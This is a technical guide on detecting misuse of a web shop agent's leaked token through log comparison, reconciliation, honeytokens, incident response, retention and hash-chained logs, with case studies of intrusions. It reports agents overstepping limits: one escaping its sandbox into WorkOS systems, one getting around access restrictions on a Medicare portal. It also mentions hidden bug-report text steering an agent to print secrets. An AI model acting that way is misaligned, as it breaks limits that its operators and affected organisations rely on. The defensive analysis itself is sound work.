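Suppose the web shop's token has a three-month history of requests from the office and from Dana's home, all on weekdays between 8 a.m. and 7 p.m. Most of them restart the shop or run its tests. The server's log then contains these two entries:

```json
{"time":"2026-10-07T10:02:31Z","token_fp":"7d3e91","source_address":"203.0.113.24","client":"coder/4.2","operation":"restart","status":200}
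{"time":"2026-10-08T03:12:07Z","token_fp":"7d3e91","source_address":"198.51.100.77","client":"curl/8.9","operation":"list_accounts","status":403}
```

The second request comes from a new address, at night, from a different program, and is for something the agent has never needed. Any one of these differences could be innocent, since Dana might be travelling or an update might have changed the name the agent's software sends. All four together are much harder to explain, although they aren't fully independent, because a trip abroad would change both the address and the hours.

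The type of operation can be the best clue. AWS describes a September 2025 intrusion in which someone exploited a flaw in a web application to get its server's temporary credentials. The first suspicious log entry was an attempt to create a user called "adm1n", which AWS refused. Six minutes later, the intruder signed in to AWS's management website through a browser. About 80 minutes after that, the intruder listed the available AI models in another AWS region, then sent one of them a prompt.

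The customer confirmed that the web application had no business reason to use AI models. Comparing the request for the list of models with the server's normal work would therefore have flagged it, even if it had come from a familiar address. A rule that flagged only refused requests would have caught the attempt to create a user but missed everything the intruder achieved afterwards.

Addresses and program names are weaker clues than behaviour because an attacker can change them. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that attackers change them when using ARTEX, a tool in which AI agents plan and carry out intrusions. Microsoft found the attackers' behaviour harder to disguise, because ARTEX sends bursts of varied requests, retries quickly and moves between stages of an attack at machine speed. According to @IT, Microsoft considers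 these bursts the most reliable sign of ARTEX.

Speed is less useful for recognising misuse of an agent's token, because the agent also works at machine speed. The web shop would have to compare a burst of commands with the agent's own busiest periods. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre also warns that attackers may build quieter tools in future.

When AWS's monitoring service flags a call, AWS advises asking the user whether they made that call, at that time, from that address. This works when a person makes the calls, but Dana may not know every command her agent sent. For an agent's calls, the reviewer has to check whether the agent-side log records the same call.

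### Refusals across unfamiliar resources

When a stranger tests what a leaked token permits, the server's log may show refused requests, within a few minutes, for several unrelated things, such as user accounts, payment records and new tokens.

The number of different resources requested matters more than the number of refusals, because a stuck agent tends to repeat the same request. An alert could count different resources and give extra weight to any the token had never requested before. It would then rank a stranger with eleven refusals across four parts of the system above an agent with forty refusals of one request.

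AWS can detect some of these clusters automatically. AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for Insights events for trails* lists one alert for unusual error rates and another for unusual numbers of calls. Not all errors are refusals, so the reviewer still has to read the error codes. Some AWS services put the error in the response instead of the main error field, so searching only that field would miss some refusals.

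### Reconciling the two logs

Reconciliation means matching each request in the service-side log with a command in the agent-side log. Unmatched requests may have come from someone else. Unlike a comparison with past behaviour, reconciliation can reveal someone who makes exactly the same requests as the agent.

Suppose Dana compares the two logs for one week. The server's log has 431 calls with the fingerprint `7d3e91`. The agent-side log has 412 commands that the laptop sent to the server, excluding those that ran only on the laptop or that a rule there blocked.

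Dana has to match the calls one by one, because subtracting one total from the other can undercount the suspicious calls. The totals differ by 19, but if three of the agent's commands had never reached the server, only 409 would have matches there, and 22 of the server's calls would be unexplained.

Dana first pairs entries that have the same operation and are no more than 30 seconds apart. This gives 391 pairs and leaves 40 calls in the server's log and 21 commands in the agent's log unpaired. The 21 are all from one afternoon, and each has a possible partner in the server's log almost exactly two minutes later, because the laptop's clock was slow. Once she corrects the timestamps, all 412 of the agent's commands have partners, and 19 of the server's calls don't.

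Two logs can record different times for the same command even when their clocks agree. AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* defines the time of an event as the moment when the request was completed, whereas a hook records a command before it starts. A database change that takes four minutes would have times four minutes apart in the two logs. Some CloudTrail entries contain the same request identifiers that the service returned to the caller, so an agent's software could save them and use them instead of times to match those calls exactly.

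Dana next checks the 19 calls for other innocent explanations:

- If the agent's software gets no reply, it may send a request again and record only one command. The extra call would come from the laptop's usual address, shortly after an identical one.
- A script such as `deploy.sh` may send its own request, which a hook doesn't record. The extra call would come from the usual address while the script was running.
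- The agent-side log may have lost entries in a crash. The extra calls would be ordinary ones, close together, at a time when the rest of the log was also silent.
- The service may have delivered the same entry twice. GitHub's *Streaming the audit log for your enterprise* warns that this can happen, so a reviewer should remove duplicates before counting.

None of these explanations fits the 19 calls. They all came from 198.51.100.77, an address the agent never used, and none repeats a call made from the laptop around the same time. The table shows what the calls requested.

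| Request | Calls | Server's response |
|---|---|---|
| List the user accounts | 5 | Refused |
| Read payment records | 3 | Refused |
| Change a user account | 2 | Refused |
| Create a new token | 1 | Refused |
| List files on the server | 4 | Succeeded |
| Print an application log | 3 | Succeeded |
| Print the settings file | 1 | Succeeded |

Dana has to investigate the damage from the stranger's 8 successful requests, while the 11 refused ones show what else the stranger wanted. The most serious success is the request for the settings file, which the laptop had blocked the agent from printing. If the file holds the password to the shop's database, the stranger now has that password too, and revoking the token won't take it away. Dana would also need to read the application logs the stranger printed, in case they contain customers' details.

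Some mismatches between the logs disappear once late entries arrive. CloudTrail can deliver entries late and in no particular order, and it marks those that were delayed. If an entry in the server's log is late, one of the agent's commands briefly has no match, which is harmless. A late entry in the agent's log is a bigger problem because the agent's own call then looks like someone else's. An automatic check could wait an hour before raising an alarm, but it would then detect real misuse an hour later.

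A failure of the service-side log is worse, because it removes the stranger's calls as well as the agent's. GitHub checks each log stream daily and emails the owners if the setup is faulty, but they have six days to fix it before entries can be lost. Several agent commands with no matching entries in the service-side log would be a reason to check whether that log is complete.

### Planting honeytokens

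A honeytoken is a credential with no legitimate use that a company plants for an intruder to find. A single call made with it is therefore enough to raise an alarm, and the reviewer largely avoids the false alarms that are common when misuse is rare.

Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025) describes how a canary token worked during a real intrusion. The company, which makes monitoring software, had planted AWS keys among the secrets stored with its code on GitHub. In April 2025, an attacker exploited a faulty automated workflow, copied some of these secrets, and ran the scanner TruffleHog to find out which ones worked. TruffleHog tested a planted key by calling AWS, and this call set off an alert in the company's chat system.

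The alert also showed how the attacker got in, because the company uses a different honeytoken in each location. Grafana Labs says it contained the intrusion within minutes and that the attacker changed no code and reached no production systems. This is one company's account of its own success, but it fits Microsoft's experience with ARTEX. According to @IT, honeytokens and other decoys reduced attack traffic and detected attacks with high precision.

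TruffleHog recognises some free honeytokens without calling AWS, so the attacker's test would not have triggered them. Grafana Labs advises caution when planting honeytokens in public repositories, where automated secret scanners may set them off. Before the company told staff about its honeytokens, a few employees triggered them by looking around. Telling staff reduces these alarms but makes the honeytokens less likely to catch a dishonest employee.

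The web shop could put a honeytoken in the same configuration file as its real token. A stranger who copied the file and tried both tokens would reveal the theft, even if their use of the real token looked normal. The agent might also try the honeytoken, for example while searching for a working password. That alarm wouldn't mean that a stranger had the file, but Dana would still want to know about it.

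A honeytoken can't show whether somebody has used the real token, because a stranger who finds only the real one, perhaps in a saved permission rule, will never use the honeytoken. The alarm also depends on the monitoring that detects the honeytoken's use, so a company should test its honeytokens occasionally by using them itself.

### Misuse that these methods miss

Each method depends on the intruder's calls differing from the agent's, or on the service recording the calls. The table shows which signs to expect in several situations, assuming the agent-side log is complete unless stated otherwise.

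| Situation | Unfamiliar source? | Refusals? | Calls without a match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger elsewhere explores what the token permits | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| A stranger elsewhere needs only permitted operations | Usually | No | Yes |
| An intruder uses the token from the agent's own laptop | No | Perhaps | Yes, if the intruder hasn't altered the log |
| A planted instruction takes control of the agent | No | Perhaps | No |
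| The service doesn't record the operation | No | No | No |

Reconciliation works well for the cases in this table except when the agent itself is the problem. If hidden text in a bug report leads the agent to print the settings file, the agent-side log contains the command and the service-side log contains the matching call, so the two logs agree. The reviewer then has to judge whether the command fitted the task, which requires context such as the fields for the request and its sources.

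A token shared by several agents makes every comparison harder. If two agents use `7d3e91` and Dana has only one agent's log, all of the other agent's calls will look like a stranger's. The token's history will also include a wider range of requests, so unusual ones will stand out less. *How we detect and notify users about leaked Datadog credentials* (Denardou, 2023) recommends a separate key for each purpose. Separate keys make use easier to trace, and the company has fewer programs to update when one leaks. For a company with several agents, this may be the easiest improvement to make.

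Many services don't log everything by default, so a stranger with a leaked token could read files for weeks without leaving an entry. AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events* explains that CloudTrail records management events, such as creating a user, by default, but not data events, such as reading a stored file. GitHub includes API requests in a company's log stream only after somebody turns this on, according to its *Audit log streaming of API requests is generally available* (2025).

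A log can also record that an operation happened without recording its content. In the AWS intrusion, CloudTrail recorded the length of the intruder's prompt (944 tokens) and of the model's reply (126 tokens), but not their text. Tokens here are fragments of text, not credentials. A separate log records the text, but only if the customer has enabled it beforehand.

An absence of refusals therefore doesn't rule out misuse. The stranger may have wanted only what the token permits, or may have learned its permissions from the file in which it leaked. A stranger who did nothing but print the web shop's settings file would have done the most serious damage in the example without triggering a refusal.

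### What to do when a token has leaked

A leaked token isn't proof of misuse, but the company should act before it knows whether anybody has used it. For the web shop, a sensible order would be:

1. Revoke the token. Dana should first save its fingerprint, because GitHub, for example, can't search for a token without its hash. She should then confirm that the server really rejects the token.
2. Preserve the logs. She copies both logs to storage that the leaked token can't reach, starting with whichever log deletes its entries soonest.
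3. Fix the exposure window. It begins when the token first became accessible to others, not when someone noticed, and ends when the server began to reject it. If nobody knows when it leaked, the window begins when the company created the token.
4. List the successful calls in the window that the agent didn't make. These determine which data, systems and other passwords need attention.
5. Look for credentials created during the window. If there are any, revoke them and search for their fingerprints too.
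6. Keep watching for the revoked token. An attempt from the laptop probably means that a program still has the old copy, while an attempt from elsewhere suggests that a stranger does.

The fifth step matters because a new credential has a new fingerprint. If the stranger had created a token, the search for `7d3e91` would have shown the token being created but nothing the stranger did with it. AWS's *What do I do if I notice unauthorized activity* recommends looking for new access keys, roles, policies and temporary credentials, and comparing their creation times with the suspicious activity.

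The stranger may also have other tokens that the company doesn't know about. *Incident report*, from the security company Expel, describes an investigation that began with stolen AWS keys. Investigators looked at the surrounding activity and found the attacker trying to use seven different keys. Dana should therefore search the server's log for 198.51.100.77 with any fingerprint, not just `7d3e91`.

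Advice differs somewhat on whether to revoke a leaked credential before investigating. AWS tells customers to deactivate a compromised key and then search its history. A guide to exposed tokens by ZackCompora, on the community site of the monitoring company Dynatrace, also puts containment before investigation, and recommends using a separate token to investigate. Denardou suggests that if important systems depend on the key, a company can first create a new one and move those systems to it. According to Microsoft's playbook, collecting details about an attacker is sometimes more important than responding immediately.

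For the web shop, revoking first is clearly better. Its agent would stop working until Dana installed a new token, which might take an hour, but an intruder could take data within minutes. The choice is harder for a company whose payments would stop if it revoked the key. Even then, waiting makes sense only if somebody is watching the intruder and can cut off access at once.

Every exposed token also has to be revoked. Grafana Labs (2026) detected an attack through a poisoned software package on 11 May 2026 and quickly replaced a large number of GitHub tokens. It missed one because it had wrongly concluded that a workflow was unaffected. The attackers used that token to download the company's source code, and on 16 May they demanded a ransom. The company might have found the missed token by checking its revoked tokens against a list of every token the affected machines could reach, or by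 continuing to monitor the tokens it believed were safe.

### When the leak is older than the log

Suppose a token leaks on day 0, a stranger uses it on day 11, and the company finds the leak on day 45. Eleven days was the average time from the theft of a credential to its exploitation, according to a report by the security company Mandiant cited in Grafana Labs' *Grafana security update*.

If the company keeps its log for 30 days, the oldest entry on day 45 is from day 15, so the stranger's calls are gone. A search by fingerprint would return only the agent's work, and reconciliation would match every remaining call. Dana could easily mistake this for evidence that nobody had misused the token.

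The table applies the same dates to the retention periods that companies describe for their own logs or those of other companies. The GitHub figures come from Splunk, which sells log search software.

| Log | Entries kept for | Days covered on day 45 | Is day 11 covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's record of Git activity, such as copying a repository | 7 days | 38 to 45 | No |
| Dynatrace's audit log | 30 days | 15 to 45 | No |
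| GitHub's other audit entries | At least 3 months, since a default search reaches back that far | All | Yes |
| Dynatrace's audit events in its Grail database | 1 year | All | Yes |

A "last used" date can mislead in the same way. Datadog, the monitoring company whose practice Denardou describes, shows when somebody last used a key only if that was within the past 30 days, or 90 days for customers who pay for its audit log. Otherwise, the page displays "No recorded usage", even if somebody used the key earlier.

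A company should therefore keep its logs for at least as long as a leak could plausibly go unnoticed, plus the time an investigation takes. It has to set this period in advance, because extending it on day 45 won't recover deleted entries from day 11. A log of one agent's calls needn't take much storage. At 431 calls a week and half a kilobyte per entry, a year of the web shop's service-side log would take up about 11 megabytes.

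## What did the logs show in real incidents?

Dana could compare two logs of the same week, but victims of real intrusions have mostly had to rely on the service-side log. That log has usually contained the evidence, though it hasn't always recorded refusals. In some cases, the victim learned of the intrusion from somebody else.

### Eleven days of valid requests at Salesloft Drift

Companies that used the chat service Drift could connect it to Salesforce, where businesses keep customer records. Drift then stored a token for each company's Salesforce account. In August 2025, an intruder obtained these tokens. Google security researchers Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in their advisory *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the intruder used the tokens from as early as 8 August until at least 18 August to export large amounts of data from many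 companies.

The advisory mentions no refused requests. The tokens were valid, and Drift presumably had permission to read the records the intruder wanted. Of the 20 internet addresses the advisory links to the intruder, 18 are exit points of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The advisory also lists four names that the intruder's software used to identify itself. A company that compared these details with Drift's usual requests could have noticed the intruder even if it saw no refusals.

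The intruder also deleted the query jobs, the tasks Salesforce ran to carry out the exports. A company that checked only its list of query jobs could therefore have wrongly concluded that nothing had been exported. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, also saw the deletions and thought they were probably meant to hide evidence. But the logs survived, according to Larsen and colleagues. The advisory directs customers to the event logs for the account Drift connected through, the record of Drift's sign-ins, and entries containing the query text. It also suggests asking Salesforce for the exact queries the intruder ran.

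The intruder was mainly looking for more credentials, and searched each export for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for the data service Snowflake. A company that has the text of the queries can identify the exported records, search them for secrets and replace those secrets. If it knows only that an export took place, it has to treat every secret in its Salesforce account as stolen.

Salesloft, which owns Drift, worked with Salesforce to revoke the tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the earliest known use. The advisory doesn't say who first noticed the theft. According to Unit 42, Salesloft has confirmed that it notified all affected customers, so some probably learned of the theft from the notice rather than from their own logs.

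Salesloft at first indicated that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the intruder had also used tokens for Drift's email connection on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then revoked those tokens, which suggests that the revocation on 20 August hadn't covered them. A customer who relied on Salesloft's first statement would have had no reason to check its email logs.

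### The five-minute case and its failed requests

Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (5 November 2026) describes agents that searched GitHub for applications' secrets and used them to enter companies' cloud accounts. In one case, which took five minutes from search to theft, the agent signed in as a service principal, an identity that Microsoft's cloud gives to a program instead of a person. It then took data from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's service for storing passwords and keys.

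*AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (GitGuardian, Help Net Security, 2026) reports that after the agent signed in successfully, a batch of its requests to Key Vault failed because they specified the wrong version of the service's interface. About 28 seconds later, the agent used the same secrets with the correct version and succeeded.

The stolen secret allowed the access, and these requests failed only because their form was wrong, so a search for permission errors alone could have missed them. The failures are still a useful sign of misuse, because a company's own program normally keeps using a version that works. A sudden batch of version errors would be odd unless somebody had just changed the program.

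Microsoft runs the service that received the requests, so it could time the correction to within seconds. The public accounts don't say when the victim noticed. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) notes that the five minutes come from one observed case and aren't an average. It adds that Microsoft treats the failures and corrections as signs of how the agents behaved. Microsoft's reading is more cautious than GitGuardian's claim that the agent needed no human help.

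Accounts differ on whether the agent was part of ARTEX, the attack tool whose bursts of requests are hard to disguise, according to Microsoft. Help Net Security places the case in a campaign built on ARTEX. Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says that Microsoft attributed the case to agentic software in general, and that the agent was a different tool of the same kind as ARTEX.

Microsoft tied the campaign to ARTEX. In its summary of the 5 November post, it says that attackers used ARTEX to search GitHub for application secrets and that agents then used the compromised applications inside companies. Cybersecurity360 was discussing a later Microsoft report, from 25 November, which also refers back to campaigns that "abused ARTEX to search public repositories for exposed secrets". Help Net Security's account of that report attributes the five-minute case only to "an AI agent". Microsoft's summary doesn't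 single out that case, so it could have involved a different tool, though this seems unlikely.

### Refusals that came during the damage

Errors caused by using the wrong version also appeared in a more destructive intrusion. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* describes an intruder, whom Microsoft calls Storm-3168, who used two of a company's service principals. The intruder used one to make more than 300 successful requests for information over about 15.5 hours, and the other to attempt more than 150 deletions and other harmful operations within 35 minutes. The main run of deletions lasted about seven minutes and included over 100 attempts to delete storage accounts, most of which succeeded.

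Locks and deletion protection blocked several attempts, and attempts to delete databases failed because the intruder specified an unsupported version. By then the intruder was already deleting data, so an alert that depended on these failures would have left the company with minutes to respond.

The 300 requests for information probably came before the deletions, and if so, they could have given a much earlier warning. But they all succeeded, so to notice them the company would have had to recognise that this identity didn't normally ask for so much information about the cloud account.

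Microsoft also found that the second service principal received five tokens during the attack. The intruder used four for deletions and the fifth to list storage and retrieve its keys. A search for one token's fingerprint would have shown only part of the attack.

The log didn't show how the intruder got in. The identifier and secret of one service principal had appeared in a public GitHub discussion, but Microsoft couldn't confirm that the intruder got them there. A service-side log can show that somebody presented a valid secret, but not where they found it.

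A refused command can also come early enough to help limit an intrusion. Microsoft (2026) describes an intruder, Storm-2949, who had taken over several employees' accounts and tried to add new credentials to a service principal, an identity used by a program. These credentials would have kept working after the company recovered the accounts. The cloud service refused because the accounts lacked the necessary permissions. The intruder carried on exploring and took over three more accounts. An alert on that refusal might have limited the intrusion, because ordinary employees rarely have a reason to add such credentials.

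### 151,000 failed guesses and a stolen credential

Storm-0940, a group that Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state, used both guessed passwords and stolen credentials in autumn 2026, and the two methods left very different records.

The guessing ran from 10 to 14 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack*. It targeted 327 accounts at eight organisations and produced more than 151,000 failed sign-ins, about 460 per account. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports that none of the guesses succeeded. The busiest day had over 111,000 failures, peaking at 2,900 a minute, and 48 accounts had more than 1,000 failures each. Even the simple threshold for failed logons that James P. Anderson Co. suggested in 1980 would have caught this.

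The group had also stolen the credentials of several cloud applications belonging to ConnectWise, which makes software for managing companies' computers. These applications already had access to customers' Microsoft 365 accounts and could sign in without a person entering a password. The group used four of the stolen credentials to sign in more than 200 times in under four minutes.

A single customer might have seen only one or two of these sign-ins, from an application it already trusted. The pattern was much clearer across many customers' logs. Huntress, a security company, saw the intruder go through customers in sorted order, a few seconds apart. By 16 October, Huntress had confirmed unauthorised sign-ins at 162 customers. A day later, it had found sign-in activity from the intruder's address at almost 1,000 customers, with successful sign-ins at more than 300.

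The stolen credentials therefore produced fewer failed sign-ins than the guesses, but they still produced some. At up to two-thirds of the customers in Huntress's later count, the activity included no successful sign-in. A stolen credential that works in one place can still cause failures when an intruder tries it in hundreds of others. A token that works on only one server, such as the web shop's, would not leave such failures in other companies' logs.

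The number of victims is uncertain. Microsoft counted more than 2,250 customers where the group tried to sign in, but The Vanguard USA notes that another outlet quoted Microsoft as saying the group had used ARTEX "to reach" that many. Cybersecurity360 also says the group authenticated at those customers. The Vanguard USA quotes Microsoft's post as giving the 2,250 figure in the same sentence as the rate of 2,900 attempts a minute, although that rate comes from the failed password guesses. None of these figures measures how many customers lost data.

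On 15 October, Huntress saw an application in one customer's account give itself the highest administrator role. Microsoft's security software has an alert for this behaviour. The intruder also added new secrets there that would expire in 2028. If the customer had revoked only ConnectWise's access, those secrets could have kept working for over a year.

The ConnectWise break-in became public on 15 October, and ConnectWise published its advisory the next day. Microsoft says the group's automated attacks began as early as September, but the reports don't give the date when the group first used ConnectWise's credentials, so it is unknown how long the misuse went undetected.

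### One test request, and an unused key

A single successful request can be enough to raise an alarm. ITPro's *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases* describes a Microsoft credential that the UK's Planning Inspectorate accidentally left on GitHub for 18 months. Chris Nesbitt-Smith, a researcher at the security company ControlPlane, found the credential and sent one request to check whether it worked. The request succeeded, and ControlPlane says the credential gave access to read and change data across the organisation's whole Microsoft 365 system.

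The Planning Inspectorate said that its monitoring tools detected this activity immediately, and that staff were already treating it as an incident when Nesbitt-Smith contacted them. It also said it identified and fixed the problem within 20 minutes of his report. If both statements are accurate, this was the fastest detection in any of these cases, and the tools detected the activity even though nothing was refused. But staff apparently still needed his report, or at least more time, to find the cause.

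The request was detected, but the leak had gone unnoticed for 18 months. The Planning Inspectorate said it had verified that no data breach occurred. To rule out earlier misuse from logs, it would have needed entries from all 18 months, and ITPro doesn't report how far back the logs went.

*Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* describes another case, an intrusion "at Barracuda" that began with an unused cloud key and spread to about ten cloud accounts in 44 hours before anyone detected it. Barracuda is a security company, and the article doesn't make clear whether it was the victim or was reporting on a customer. It also doesn't name the log that held the evidence or mention any refusals, so the 44-hour figure deserves less weight than the figures from Microsoft and Google.

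If the account is right, the first call made with that key was a missed chance to detect the misuse. An unused key is almost a honeytoken, so a company could set an alert for any use of it, but revoking it is simpler and safer.

### Cases that bear only on logging and delay

Other incidents involved no leaked or stolen token but still show how long unauthorised access can go unnoticed. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports one in which a security researcher was testing agents with ARTEX when an agent escaped its isolated environment and got into an internal sales application at WorkOS, a company that provides software for developers. WorkOS said the agent's contact with its systems was unintended.

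The application accepted a predictable credential that developers were meant to use only on their own computers. Nothing limited how much data the agent could extract, and monitoring didn't flag the activity. WorkOS acknowledged being slow to detect the requests, but the article doesn't include the length of the delay. The researcher came forward and confirmed deleting the customer data without sharing it.

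WorkOS may have logged the agent's requests in full even though its monitoring missed them. The requests may have produced few refusals, because the credential worked. An alert on the amount of data leaving the application would have been more useful than one on errors.

WorkOS has since blocked internet access to its internally developed tools and replaced the credentials for connected services. These changes would make a repeat less likely, but the company would still need an alert for large exports in case somebody gained access another way.

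The delay was longer in the incident discussed in Infosecurity Magazine, in which an OpenAI agent got around access restrictions on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent accessed the portal on 18 June 2026, and the government received a report of it on 10 September, 84 days later. Whoever made the report may have noticed the access earlier, but an investigator at the portal would still need logs going back to 18 June.

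The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, is unusual because investigators had both the company's logs and logs recovered from the agents. They used these to reconstruct roughly 17,600 actions.

At one minute per action, a person would need about 293 hours to read all the actions, or more than seven weeks of full-time work. So even when the log is complete, investigators have to use software to group the actions first.

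Victims rarely get the log kept by an intruder's agent, but Amazon has received parts of some. From 3 October to 5 November 2026, it ran decoys that looked like services offering language models. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* reports that attackers' agents sent these decoys requests containing records of the attackers' campaigns. This is plausible, because an agent's software sends the model the results of earlier commands. In the most significant ARTEX campaign Amazon saw, the attackers stole keys for language models and used them to search for more credentials.

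### Comparing the delays

The table shows what public reports of the incidents establish. "None reported" means that the public report mentions no refusals or errors, although the log may have contained some.

| Case | Where the evidence was | Refusals or errors | Who noticed | Known delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift tokens | Salesforce's logs | None reported | Unclear | 12 days from first known use to revocation |
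| Theft from Key Vault | Microsoft's cloud | Version errors, corrected after about 28 seconds | Microsoft reported it | Unknown |
| Storm-3168's deletions | Microsoft's cloud | Some blocked or failed deletions | Microsoft traced it | Unknown |
| ConnectWise's applications | Customers' sign-in logs | Failed sign-ins at many customers | Huntress, among others | Unknown |
| Storm-0940's password guessing | Sign-in logs | More than 151,000 failures | Microsoft reported it | Unknown |
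| Planning Inspectorate | Its monitoring tools | None reported | The Planning Inspectorate | None after the test request, by its own account |
| "At Barracuda" | Unclear | None reported | Unclear | 44 hours |
| WorkOS | Unclear | None reported | The researcher came forward | Late, but no figure |
| Medicare portal | Unclear | Access restrictions | Unclear | 84 days until the government heard |

Averaging these delays would be a mistake because they end at different events. The Barracuda delay ends when somebody detected the intrusion, the Drift delay when Salesloft revoked the tokens, and the Medicare delay when the government received a report. If somebody at Salesloft noticed the misuse on 18 August, for example, detection took 10 days and the response took another two.

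The starting dates are also uncertain. Larsen and colleagues say the Drift intruder was active "as early as" 8 August, the date of the earliest activity they found. If older logs had already been lost, the true delay could be longer.

A weekly review of the right log might have found the Drift intruder within seven days, if the reviewer had noticed that the addresses were unfamiliar. It would not have stopped Storm-3168, who did most of the damage in seven minutes using an identity whose delete permissions were far too broad.

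Refusals were a less reliable sign of misuse than they might seem from the web shop's example. The clearest run of failures came from password guessing that never succeeded. In the Key Vault case, the errors came after a valid sign-in, less than a minute before the agent got its data. A company that relied mainly on refusals to detect misuse would probably have caught the guessing and missed the Drift intruder.

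### Incidents that never become public

These cases are a biased sample because somebody noticed each intrusion and told the public about it. The table can't include intrusions that no log recorded or that nobody recognised in a log.

Published incidents make detection look faster than it is because they leave out misuse that nobody detected. Suppose intruders misuse 100 leaked tokens. The owners detect 50 of the cases within two weeks and 20 later, and never learn of the other 30. Even if they publish every case they find, 71% of the published cases will have been detected within two weeks, compared with 50% of all cases. The number of undetected cases is unknown, so no simple adjustment can correct the published figures.

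Which incidents get reported also affects which signs of misuse seem useful. An intruder who causes thousands of errors is more likely to appear in a report than one who reads a few files from a familiar address. Companies with good logs can also describe incidents in more detail, so the public cases probably overstate how much a typical victim's log would show.

ARTEX, which does not hide its activity by default according to Help Net Security, accounts for a large share of the recent cases. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Google's researchers expect quieter attacks by fully autonomous agents within three to six months. A detector that works well on this autumn's incidents may therefore be less effective next year.

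Even a large investigation can leave the number of victims uncertain. The security company CrowdStrike found that another group, which it calls VAPOR PANDA, had used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days. It confirmed that the attackers were active after breaking in at nine of them. Some of the others may have blocked the attack, but there may also be victims that CrowdStrike did not confirm. Olly Maxwell of Huntress told ITPro that highly capable attackers sometimes keep valid administrator keys for later use. Such a key might leave little or no trace for months.

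Intrusions by researchers partly avoid this problem because the researcher may come forward even if the logs didn't reveal the activity. The Planning Inspectorate says it detected the researcher at once, while WorkOS's monitoring didn't flag the agent. Two cases are too few to estimate how often monitoring works, and researchers may behave differently from criminals.

A company can run tests to measure how often it misses a misused credential. For example, the web shop could have a trusted colleague use a token with few permissions from an unfamiliar computer, without telling the person who reviews the logs. The shop would record whether an alarm followed and how long it took. If six of ten tests raised an alarm, the shop would know about the four misses, which it might never discover in a real intrusion.

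## Can the log be trusted after a break-in?

Salesforce's event logs survived the Drift intrusion, but the log on Dana's laptop would be easier to destroy. It is an ordinary file owned by her account, so the agent and anyone who breaks into the account can edit or delete it just as she can. Elastic acknowledges the same weakness on its Macs, where a developer's account can edit the log file before a separate program sends the entries off the machine.

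Someone with this access could change, delete or invent entries, or stop the logging program. Intruders usually forge log files to hide or fake evidence, according to *SealFS* (Soriano-Salvador and Guardiola-Múzquiz, 2021). An agent could do similar damage by accident, for example by deleting old logs to free space on a full disk.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

The simplest defence is to send each entry promptly to another machine, where neither the agent's account nor its token can alter it. Cryptography adds much less once this is done. Schneier and Kelsey point out in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998) that a company with a fast, reliable and constant connection to a trusted machine can just store the log there.

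The web shop could set up, under a separate account, a collector that accepts new entries but refuses changes and deletions. The laptop would need a credential to send entries, and an intruder could use it to add false entries but not to remove the true ones the collector already had. The collector shouldn't run on the shop's own server, because an intruder who used the leaked token to take over the server could then reach the log as well.

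Any delay in sending log entries gives an intruder on the laptop a chance to intercept some of them. Claude Code sends events every five seconds by default, which exposes a few seconds' worth, whereas a nightly upload would expose up to a day's worth.

No cryptographic method can prevent someone from deleting a log, as Schneier and Kelsey note. Preventing deletion requires hardware that can't overwrite what it has written, such as a write-once disk. They mention that the investigator Cliff Stoll attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

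### How a hash chain works

A company may also want to detect changes to a log that it can't send away immediately, or one that it leaves with somebody it doesn't fully trust. A hash chain is the usual method. A hash function turns a record of any length into a short value of fixed length, and even a small change to the record produces a different value. In a chain, the software computes each hash from the new record and the hash before it:

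h_i = H(h_(i−1), record_i)

Here H is the hash function, and h_0 is a public starting value. Each hash depends on all the records up to that point, because the previous hash is one of its inputs.

A toy hash function makes this easy to check by hand. Each record has a number, and its hash is found by multiplying the previous hash by 7, adding the record's number and keeping the last two digits. With a starting value of 0, the first record, numbered 12, has a hash of 12. The second, numbered 45, gives 7 × 12 + 45 = 129, so its hash is 29. The last column shows the hashes if someone replaces the second record with a harmless command numbered 20.

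| Record | Number | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restart the shop | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2. Print the settings file (blocked) | 45 | 29 | 4 |
| 3. Run the tests | 30 | 33 | 58 |
| 4. Change the database | 58 | 89 | 64 |

Suppose an intruder changes the second record but leaves the hashes alone. A reviewer who recalculates them gets 4 for that record, where the file has 29. If the intruder corrects that hash, the third one no longer matches, because the calculation gives 58 and the file has 33. To hide the change, the intruder has to replace every hash from the second record to the end.

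The toy function has only 100 possible hashes, so an intruder could easily find a different record with the same hash. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find such a record.

### What a hash chain leaves undetected

An intruder who controls the whole file can replace every hash. The hashes in the last column form a valid chain, so a reviewer who has only the file can't tell that it is forged. The intruder can also delete the third and fourth records, which leaves a shorter valid chain that ends in 29.

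The reviewer can detect both changes by comparing the file with a copy of the original final hash, 89, kept where the intruder can't reach it. The web shop's laptop could send its latest hash to another machine every minute. At 32 bytes per hash, this would use about 46 kilobytes a day. The other machine has to keep the old hashes and refuse to replace them.

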